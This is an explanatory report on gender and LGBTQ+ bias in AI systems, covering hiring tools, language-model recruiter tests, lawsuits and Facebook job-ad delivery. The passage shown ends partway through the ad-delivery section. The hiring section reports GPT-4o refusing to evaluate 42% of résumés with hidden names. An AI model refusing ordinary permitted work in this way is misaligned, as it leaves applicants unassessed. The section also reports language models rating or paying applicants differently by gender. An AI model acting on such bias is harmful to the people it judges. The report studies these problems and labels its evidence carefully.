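# Documented cases of gender and LGBTQ+ bias in deployed AI systems

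## What counts as a documented case, and how bias enters an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank job applicants, choose who sees an advert, remove social media posts, label photographs, and translate or write text. Most of them learn by finding patterns in examples, called training data. A system has a gender bias when it systematically and unfairly treats people differently by gender, whether in what they get from it, how well it works for them or how it portrays them. This bias usually disadvantages women, though some recent results show the reverse. Anti-LGBTQ+ bias is the same kind of unfair treatment of people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer. A transgender person's gender differs from the sex on their birth record, while a cisgender person's gender matches it. A non-binary person is not exclusively a man or a woman.

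*I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, lists several forms of anti-LGBTQ+ bias found in earlier research. Language software performs worse on text that mentions LGBTQ+ people. Moderation systems flag such text disproportionately often, and developers' filters remove it from training data. Generated text, images and audio show LGBTQ+ people in narrow or stereotyped ways.

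In this report, a documented case requires a system in real use by an organisation or the public, and evidence that an outsider can examine. In much research on bias, researchers instead give a released model a simulated task, such as sorting invented résumés. The results can show what the model is prone to do, but no one lost a job because of them, so trials and simulated tasks are labelled as such throughout.

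### Two kinds of harm

Allocative harm means that a group gets less of something, such as jobs, credit or services. Representational harm means that a system stereotypes, demeans, mislabels or leaves out a group. One system can cause both. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a search engine that shows adverts about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. The adverts stereotype African Americans, which is a representational harm. If they also lead to discrimination against a loan applicant, that harm is allocative.

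Allocative harm is easier to prove than representational harm, because someone can count the jobs denied or the loans reduced. Representational harm often has no single victim. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, argue that it affects the standing of a whole group; one of their examples is image software that tags photographs of female doctors "nurse". Unequal performance, as when a speech recogniser mishears women more often than men, falls between the two. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats it as a separate category, partly because performance is easier to test than real-world loss is to measure, and one might expect unequal performance to lead to such loss.

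### How bias gets in

Suresh and Guttag think "biased data", the usual explanation for bias in AI systems, covers too many different faults to be useful. In their hypothetical example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and she reduces the problem by collecting more photographs of women. A colleague is building software that predicts which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He also collects more data on women, but this doesn't help because the raters undervalued women and their new ratings repeat the fault.

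An AI system can learn bias from accurate records if the past they describe was unequal. If a law firm trained software on forty years of promotions, during which it made almost no women partners, the software would learn to associate partnership with men. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and better measurement doesn't remove it. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5% women is a question about values.

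Bias from a badly chosen target is harder to notice. Suppose a supermarket chain wants reliable staff and trains its software to predict unbroken years of service. Women who took maternity leave then count as unreliable. The chain has measured continuous service instead of reliability, and the resulting errors fall mostly on women.

Deleting the gender column from the data may not help either, because other features can act as proxies, indicating gender or sexuality without naming it, as the name of a women's college does. Amazon's experimental résumé scorer is the best-known example. A charity's grant software could likewise have no field for sexuality but give fewer points to people who volunteered at a Pride festival, because past reviewers scored them lower. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which human graders scored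 résumés significantly lower when they contained items associated with queerness. Software trained on such grades can easily reproduce the bias.

Other faults lie in the label scheme. A gender classifier is software that assigns a gender label to a face or body, and it usually has only the labels male and female. If a swimming pool used one to open either the men's or the women's changing room, neither choice would be right for a non-binary visitor, and a million more training photographs would not change that. Katzman and colleagues point out that such classifiers assume that gender is visible and that there are only two genders.

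Missing groups are a different problem, one that more data can help fix. If a clinic's dosing software was trained on data from almost no transgender patients on hormones, it has little basis for calculating their doses. Tomasev and colleagues describe a research model for predicting who would contract HIV. When its developers tested it on held-back data, it identified 46.4% of the future cases among men and none of those among women. Suresh and Guttag note that even a perfectly representative sample can leave this problem in place, since a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

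Bias can also come from what the software is designed to maximise. Suppose an online bookshop shows each visitor the books that similar visitors click on most, and six in a hundred boys click on an astronomy book, compared with five in a hundred girls. Software designed only to maximise clicks may end up showing the book almost entirely to boys, even though the difference in interest is tiny and nobody intended that result.

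Bias can then grow through feedback, when a system's outputs become its new data. The bookshop's next sales records show that boys buy astronomy books and girls don't, because girls never saw them. The next version of the software learns from those records and is more biased than the first.

### How cases come to light

Employees who have seen a system's code can often explain causes that outsiders could not guess, but they tend to speak anonymously, and others cannot check what they say. Journalists can use documents, screenshots and named witnesses to establish that something happened, but seldom how often it happens. For example, one couple with unequal credit limits is little more than a reason to investigate the lender.

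A paired test gives a system two inputs that differ only in gender or identity and compares the outputs. A consistent difference between the outputs is strong evidence that gender or identity caused it. But the inputs are artificial, so the test doesn't measure how many real people were disadvantaged.

Outside audits of real records fill that gap when the auditors can get the records. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained data on about 4.2 million applications that went through pymetrics, a firm that screens applicants with online games. This was the first study to follow the same applicants across many employers. They note that a study of one employer cannot show whether the same people also fail elsewhere, that made-up applications don't expose the process behind the reply, and that an audit of a frozen copy of the software cannot show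 outcomes in use. However, gender was missing for 52% of applicants in their data, and their main findings concern race.

Unlike the other sources, regulators and courts can demand internal documents and decide whether a practice broke the law. Dutch and French equality bodies, for example, have decided whether Meta's handling of job adverts was lawful. But a complaint or lawsuit alone proves only that somebody made an accusation, and a settlement usually leaves open whether the accusation was true. A decision that a company broke no law also does not show that its software treated everyone equally.

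This report therefore distinguishes between findings by a court or regulator, measured audits, companies' own admissions and unproven allegations, and labels each one accordingly.

### One hiring round, measured several ways

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and we know that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. Software flags some of the applicants for rejection. Here are two versions of that software.

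| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Version A: passes | 60 | 45 |
| Version A: suitable but rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Version B: passes | 50 | 50 |
| Version B: suitable but rejected | 12 | 2 |

Under version A, the selection rate, the share of applicants who pass, is 60% for men and 45% for women. The difference is 15 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.75 (45 divided by 60). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny if the difference is also too large to attribute to chance. In the test as Bommasani and colleagues describe it, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Here it is about 2.1, so version A fails.

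Judged by its error rates, Version A treats men and women equally. A false positive here is a suitable applicant whom the software flags for rejection. The false positive rate is 10% for both sexes (6 of 60 suitable men and 4 of 40 suitable women). Version A also lets through 15% of the unsuitable applicants of each sex.

Version B passes 50 men and 50 women, so the gap in selection rates is zero and the ratio is 1. But it wrongly rejects 12 of the 60 suitable men (20%) and 2 of the 40 suitable women (5%), a gap of 15 points in women's favour. Each version therefore passes one test and fails the other. Whenever the two groups differ in the share of suitable people, a screen with equal error rates must pass them at different rates, unless it is no better than chance.

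The same gap can also come with a different ratio. Selection rates of 90% and 75% differ by 15 points, as in version A, but their ratio is 0.83, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

Which measure should count depends largely on where the 60 and the 40 came from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts the assumption that records reflect real differences between people with the assumption that the groups are equal and the records distort this. If the figures are sound, version A looks defensible. But if they come from managers who underrated women, its equal error rates mean only that it reproduces the managers' judgments consistently.

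Combining results across jobs can also hide adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues found that, across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold. When they analyzed each job separately, as US guidelines require, the software had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Combined figures could hide gender bias in the same way.

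### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sex. Software that subtracts points from every woman would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination is a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification, like the supermarket's preference for unbroken service. The rough equivalents in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate impact doesn't require intent to discriminate, which is why lawyers use it when software makes the decision.

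A number like 0.75 is only the first step in such a case. *PopResume* (2026) explains that under Title VII, the US law against discrimination at work, the claimant first shows a disparity, often with the four-fifths rule. This does not establish what caused the gap, and liability then depends on whether a real business need explains it. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) notes that in US civil rights law the two kinds of claim often arise together in practice. An investigator can test for direct use of a trait or a close proxy, and separately for the effect of everything else.

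Disparate impact claims are under political pressure in the United States. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports growing scepticism towards them in the Trump administration, and in 2026 the federal housing department proposed a rule to withdraw its standard for such claims.

### Why sexuality and transgender status are harder to audit

The calculations above all started from counts of men and women. Employers and governments routinely record sex, and where they don't, auditors can often guess it fairly well from first names. Counts by sexuality or transgender status are usually missing. Tomasev and colleagues call these "unobserved characteristics" and give several reasons for the missing data. The people who designed the form may not have thought to ask. Answering may be unsafe, since people who are exposed can lose their jobs or, in some countries, their freedom or lives. The law may forbid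 recording the information. Some identities also shift over time and between settings, so a fixed category misdescribes them.

*Queer In AI* (2023) warns that the obvious remedy, collecting more data, exposes queer people to serious privacy risks and even violence. Software that infers sexuality from medical notes or browsing history can also out people who have told nobody, even when it is used to check for fairness.

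Auditors can still run paired tests, which need no personal records, or work with volunteers. In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) took another approach and asked 16 queer conference attendees to examine four types of AI system for harms that overall averages might hide. The participants traced many of the harms to how developers define the problem and collect data. These findings can help auditors decide where to look, but they are weak evidence because the groups had 30 minutes for their analysis, examined no actual product, and had no conventional audit of the same systems for comparison.

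Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of data on a person's sexual orientation, with some exceptions, but does not list sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widens an exception that already let developers of high-risk AI systems use such data to find and correct bias. The exception now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. They may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the change to 27 July 2026. The regulation states that this permission does not oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias.

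## Hiring: Amazon's résumé scorer and today's language models

Amazon began building software to score job applicants in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. The public learned of the project in October 2018, when Reuters published Dastin's article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. The article contains no test results, so it doesn't show how much lower women scored or how many applicants the software affected.

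### Amazon's experimental scorer

About a dozen people in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering office built the tool. They made 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location. The models looked for about 50,000 terms that had appeared on past candidates' résumés. The tool gave applicants one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said everyone wanted a machine that would take in 100 résumés and return the best five, whom Amazon would then hire.

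By 2015 Amazon had realised that its scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to programming languages and other skills that most applicants listed. According to one source, verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score.

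The sources blamed the training data, ten years of résumés sent to Amazon, mostly by men. This explanation is incomplete, because a shortage of women in the data doesn't by itself cause software to mark women down. It can have that effect if the software scores applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, or if it predicts whom recruiters will choose and those recruiters chose men more readily. Dastin doesn't report what Amazon trained the models to predict, so either is possible.

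Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the software might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Executives eventually lost hope in the project, and Amazon dropped it. Bias is the reason usually given, but the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random.

It is also unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The scores may have influenced some hiring decisions, but nobody has shown that they did. So the tool was an experiment whose recommendations recruiters saw, rather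 than a deployed system with a measured effect.

Amazon kept a much weaker version for routine tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Another source said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

### Why deleting a word leaves the bias in place

A hypothetical example shows why Amazon's edits were unreliable. Suppose equal numbers of equally good men and women apply to a firm, but past managers gave every man four stars and every woman two, so the average rating is three. The firm's software sets each term's weight to the average past rating of the résumés that contain it, minus three.

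| Term | Share of résumés with this term that came from women | Average past rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python" | 50% | 3.0 | 0 |
| "women's" | 100% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| "softball" | 90% | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| "executed" | 10% | 3.8 | +0.8 |

A new applicant's score is three stars plus the weights of the terms on the résumé. A woman who lists Python and captained the women's softball team scores 1.2 stars (3 − 1.0 − 0.8), while a man who lists Python and "executed" a project scores 3.8.

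The firm notices the problem and sets the weight of "women's" to zero. The woman's score rises to 2.2 and the man's stays at 3.8, so the gap shrinks from 2.6 stars to 1.6. The software no longer uses any word that refers to sex, but the gap is still large because "softball" and "executed" act as proxies for sex.

The firm could delete "softball" too, but among 50,000 terms, many will be slightly more common on one sex's résumés, and some of them, like "executed", look relevant to the job. Retraining on the same unfair ratings doesn't help and can undo part of the repair, because most real systems set all their weights together. When engineers remove one gendered term, training shifts some of its weight to terms that tend to appear alongside it. A better check is to compare the scores of equally qualified men and women, whatever words produced them.

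### Language models as recruiters

Amazon trained its models on its own records. An employer today can use a language model instead, which is a system trained on large amounts of text that can write or judge text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The employer writes an instruction, adds the advert and the résumé, and asks for a verdict. Researchers can copy this procedure cheaply, so there are now several large paired tests of how language models judge applicants. (Bias can also enter earlier, when software decides who sees a job advert, or when a language model writes the résumé and makes a woman younger.)

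Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each job, they invented pairs of applicants, a man and a woman with the same education, work history and age, so that only the name differed. Each prompt contained one applicant and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether this person should get a phone interview. Thirteen models each evaluated the applicants in 48,048 pairs.

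Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the one 2023 model in the test, favoured men. It accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. In 1,750 pairs it accepted the man and rejected the woman, and in 827 pairs it did the opposite. In the other 95% of pairs, the applicant's sex made no difference to the answer.

Ten of the other twelve models favoured women. Their gaps ranged from 0.18 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 5.80 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 next highest at 2.12. A gap of 5.80 points means that if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply with the same résumés, 58 more women than men get an interview. The Gemma result loses statistical significance after a correction for testing many models at once. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no measurable gap.

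Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found much the same. Nearly all the models preferred women, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026).

### Which jobs the models give to women

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found the opposite for most of the models they tested. They used 332,044 adverts from an Indian government job portal and six fairly small models that anyone can download. For each advert, the models chose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. Ministral, a French model, chose the woman least often, for 1.4% of adverts, and Google's Gemma 2 chose her most often, for 87.3%. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the most balanced, at 41.0%.

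This test measures which sex a model associates with each job. It is weak evidence of how the models would judge real applicants, because the prompt contained no résumés and a model could base its choice only on the advert and the candidates' sex. A careful recruiter would refuse to choose on that basis, but Llama 3.1 refused for only 6% of adverts, and the other models for 1.5% or fewer.

Men were more likely to get the interview for construction jobs, and women for personal care jobs. Llama 3.1 chose women more often when an advert mentioned empathy, basic typing or flexible hours, and men more often when it mentioned advanced coding, frequent travel or night shifts.

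An employer who checks only the overall selection rate would miss this sorting. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for exactly half the adverts, then examined which adverts those were. Between 21% and 38% of the women would still have had to change occupation for men and women to be spread evenly across occupations. For most models, the jobs that went to women also paid less. The difference was about 9% for Llama 3.1 and about 57% for Ministral, though with the older Llama 3 the women's jobs paid about 16% more.

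About 2% of the adverts openly asked for a man or a woman, which many countries prohibit. The models mostly followed these requests, with agreement ranging from 55% to 92% on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Employers therefore can't rely on the models to ignore an unlawful preference in an advert.

The result also depended heavily on the personality the researchers assigned the model. Llama 3.1 chose the woman for 11% of adverts when told to be disagreeable, and for more than 95% when told to be very open to new experiences.

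### More offers, lower pay

A model can favour women on one question and men on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real, anonymised résumés and asked separately how qualified each candidate was from 1 to 10, whether the model would hire them, and what annual pay it would offer. In one version of the test, the names were typically male or female. In another, the names were gender-neutral, and pronouns in brackets after the name showed the gender.

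Across all seven models, women were 14.46% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and they generally received higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money.

The pay gap was mostly small. In the worst case, the French model Mistral, instructed to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. When Gerszberg and colleagues combined all fields, the gap shrank to under three cents. They report that women working full-time in the United States actually earned 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2024.

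The researchers asked each question independently, and every candidate in the pay question already had the job, so any tendency to hire more marginal female candidates cannot explain why the models offered women less.

This is also one of the few hiring tests to include non-binary applicants, identified by the pronouns "they/them". The models generally rated them as more qualified than men or women but showed no consistent preference for or against hiring them. Mistral and the smallest LLaMA 2 model offered them lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a mid-sized LLaMA 2 offered them higher pay. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that some models may not have understood the pronouns. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so the models are now old.

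The same pattern can appear when applicants ask chatbots for help. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova and colleagues gave models descriptions of different users. The described user's identity made almost no difference to the models' scores on an exam covering many subjects. But when the researchers asked what salary the user should request, the answers showed pronounced bias, with lower figures for women. A woman who follows such advice could lose money even if the employer uses no AI.

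### Attempts to remove the bias

Gerszberg and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, a diversity instruction telling the models to be fair, and separately asked the models to explain their answers. Neither reliably reduced the bias. Asking for explanations also made the models hire between 15% and 40% fewer people overall, depending on the test.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested the remedy more directly, in Japanese. They rewrote 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, equivalent to one extra point in about one comparison out of six. The effect was clearest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was weaker in DeepSeek-V3 and too small to distinguish from chance in Llama 3.3 70B.

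Women even scored higher than men on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan. If the models were simply reflecting Japanese working life, men would likely have scored higher.

The researchers then added an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The average gap fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change that could be due to chance. The gap in Llama 3.3 70B grew enough to become statistically significant. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

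Removing the names worked much better, eliminating nearly all of the women's advantage. This was almost inevitable because the man's and the woman's documents differed only in the name, so once a filter had replaced it with a placeholder, the model received the same text twice. Even then, the two scores differed in 17% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the setting that should make answers repeatable. Real résumés contain women's colleges, softball teams and periods of parental leave, which a name filter leaves in. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages brought bias back after the names were removed.

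The filter also made GPT-4o refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés with hidden names, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety rules. An employer who hides names should check that the software still assesses every applicant.

### Why many tests now favour women

Gao and colleagues think the cause is the training that developers add after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. In this later stage, developers reward answers that people rate highly, and they often try to reduce bias. If they overcorrected a bias towards men, they could have created one towards women. The researchers' own test results fit this explanation. The one model that favoured men is the oldest, and models that favoured Black applicants over white ones also tended to favour women, as one might expect if the same training caused both.

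However, the argument from age relies on a single 2023 model, and tests of similar models had different results. Hoffstedde and colleagues describe JobFair, a 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. Gerszberg and colleagues also tested mostly 2023 models, which generally favoured women. The models that favoured men in the Indian test came out in 2024, after the supposed reversal.

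Even the same model can give different results in different tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gap when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes-or-no answer, but it clearly preferred women when Hoffstedde and colleagues asked it for a score. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern. The type of question therefore seems to matter at least as much as the model's age. Researchers could isolate the effect of the later training by running the same test on a model before and after that stage. Gao and colleagues did not do this, and Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish the cause.

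The models favour women when asked "Would you hire this person?" but not when asked for a salary figure. A general push in favour of women should raise their pay offers as well as their chances of getting the job. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models overcompensate on questions where bias is an obvious risk, while subtler biases remain. This would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

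Another possible explanation is order effects, in which a model shown two candidates in one prompt may choose one because of its position in the list. Rozado examined this effect alongside gender, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi swapped the order of "Mr." and "Ms." to check that it did not drive their results. Order effects can't explain the preference for women in the other tests, where each prompt contained only one candidate.

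The artificial résumés are a more serious concern. In most of these tests the man and the woman have identical records, so the tests measure only the response to a name or pronoun. Real men and women often describe similar work in different words. A model could raise the score slightly for a female name but lower it more for the way many women write about their achievements, much as Amazon's tool favoured "executed", a word more common on men's résumés. The tests would then report a bias in favour of women even though real women were at a disadvantage.

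All of these results come from simulated decisions, whereas real employers write their own instructions, set their own cut-offs and often have a person read the output. To find out what happened to real applicants, researchers need data like the pymetrics records, but with fewer gaps in the gender data.

### Workday and Meta in court

A lawsuit can sometimes force companies to hand over such records, but applicants rarely know enough to sue. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin in 2018 that candidates might never find out that software had assessed them. US workers can also expect less government help. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law told its staff in September 2025 to close all investigations based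 on disparate impact. Workers can still bring such cases themselves.

The most prominent private case is against Workday, whose software employers use to manage and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, at first alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Maatman and colleagues explain that Mobley asked in November 2025 to add sex discrimination claims and three more plaintiffs, and that the court allowed the late change.

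In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) lists women among the groups that the plaintiffs say the software disadvantaged. Workday calls the claims false and says its software looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. The judge has not ruled on whether the claims are true.

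The plaintiffs have had trouble obtaining the evidence that would settle the matter. Workday tests its software for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Workday did have to hand over workforce reports it had prepared for the government, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

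The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's filings of 10 November. The plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday says these classes would include millions of applicants. It argues that it is only a software vendor, that each employer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, and that recruiters make the decisions.

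Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, rejection alone is poor evidence that the software was responsible. But the comparison doesn't show whether men and women fared equally, and it comes from a party to the case. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

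The other case concerns layoffs. *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that a group of Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over its plan to cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. They allege that Meta chose whom to lay off partly by using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, counts of how much each person used AI tools, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. Employees on leave cannot add to these measures, and the suit claims that Meta made no allowance for this. If so, Meta made the same mistake as the supermarket that measured reliability by unbroken service.

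Eight of the 26 plaintiffs are women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who had taken parental leave. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the process "falls more heavily on women than on men", because women take more leave for pregnancy and care. This is a claim of indirect discrimination, and to prove it they would need to compare the men and women among all 8,000 people with the rest of the workforce, since 26 people are too few to establish a pattern. Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions.

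Judge William Orrick refused in July to stop the layoffs, which were due to begin on the 22nd. He found that the workers had not shown that losing their jobs would cause irreparable harm, which an emergency order requires (Carrier Management, 2026). Their lawyers stressed that he had also recognised "serious questions" about Meta's conduct.

By late August the judge sounded more doubtful. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that the workers were likely to win, and he thought the dispute probably belonged in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). Arbitration is private, so the public may never learn how Meta chose whom to lay off.

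## Facebook's delivery of job adverts to men and women

Software often determines which social media users see a job advert. An employer can ask Facebook to show an advert to every adult in a region and later find that nine in ten viewers were men. Researchers and campaigners have measured such gaps many times, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have decided that they amount to unlawful discrimination. The evidence is unusually good because anyone can buy adverts on Facebook, which then reports how many men and women saw them.

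### How an advert reaches a person

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides advertising on Facebook into two stages. In the first, the advertiser supplies the text and picture, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in Ohio. Choosing the audience is called targeting. The advertiser also chooses whether Facebook should show the advert to as many people as possible or look for people who are likely to click on it or apply.

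In the second stage, called delivery, Facebook decides which members of that audience actually see the advert. Whenever a user's screen has room for one, Facebook runs an automatic auction among all the adverts whose audience includes that user. It normally bids on the advertiser's behalf, within the budget. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the adverts:

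total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction by Facebook's software of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The advertiser never sees this prediction.

Suppose a garage wants to hire a mechanic and targets men and women alike. Facebook bids $2 per click, ignoring the quality score for simplicity. The software predicts that a typical man will click 1.2% of the time and a typical woman 0.8%, so the advert is worth 2.4 cents in an auction for a man's screen and 1.6 cents in an auction for a woman's. If the best rival advert is worth 2 cents in both auctions, the man sees the garage's advert and the woman doesn't. Over thousands of such auctions, the audience ends up almost entirely male. Yet if equal numbers of men and women had seen the advert, women would have made 40% of the clicks.

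The same thing can happen when the software expects men and women to click equally often. If it predicts a 1% click rate for everyone, the garage's advert is always worth 2 cents. Shops and cosmetics firms pay more to reach women, so the best rival advert is worth 2.2 cents for a woman and 1.8 cents for a man. The garage again reaches only men. If it raised its bid to $2.50, its advert would be worth 2.5 cents and would win both auctions, so in this case the size of the budget affects whether women see the advert.

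Public criticism at first concerned targeting. In October 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as gender and race. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Facebook removed that option only after two and a half years and several legal fights. The US housing department then sued Facebook, partly over delivery. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role in discrimination.

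### The first experiments

In a field test published in 2019, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, intending the adverts to reach men and women equally. More men than women saw them. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the work, this happened even though Facebook had more female users and women who saw the adverts were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation was that if women click more, competition among advertisers raises the price of reaching them, so an advertiser with an ordinary budget loses more of the auctions for women.

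Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running one advert at six daily budgets, from $1 to $50, targeting the same audience each time. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and fewer than 45% at high budgets. The budget alone can therefore skew who sees an advert, though the effect was moderate.

The content of the advert mattered far more. The researchers ran one advert for bodybuilding and another for cosmetics, with equal budgets and both targeted at all US adults. The bodybuilding advert's audience was over 75% male, and the cosmetics advert's was over 90% female. The researchers then removed the text, headline and picture and added them back separately. With only a web link left, the audiences were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding back the headline and text had little effect on the audiences, while the picture produced nearly all of the gap.

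The researchers tested whether Facebook was simply responding to clicks by making pictures so transparent that users saw only a white square, while the image file still contained the original picture. When they targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% male for the invisible "feminine" ones. Users could not have responded to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the image files automatically and used the result to choose the audience.

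Facebook also delivered job adverts unevenly to men and women. Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, using five different pictures for each and linking every advert to real vacancies. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male, while in the most extreme case 85% of those who saw an advert for supermarket cashiers were women. Janitor adverts also went mostly to women. Price can't explain these differences, because the adverts ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, and so faced the same competitors.

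### Separating qualification from bias

US employment law allows a preference based on qualifications that a job really requires, so Facebook could still have argued in its defence that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation.

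The researchers advertised jobs in pairs. Both jobs in a pair required much the same qualifications, but one was at a company or in an industry that employed far more women.

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
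| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% at jewellers) |

The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time, with neutral wording and pictures, and targeted the same people. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is presumably qualified to deliver groceries, so if Facebook chose its audience by qualification alone, women should make up the same share of both audiences. That share needn't be 50%. If more men were online that day, or women were more expensive to reach, both adverts would be affected equally.

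To decide whether a difference was more than chance, the researchers calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, s is the share in both combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. In one run on LinkedIn, women made up 49% of the audience for Domino's (233 of 474) and 54% of the audience for Instacart (232 of 426). That gives a Z of about 1.6, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

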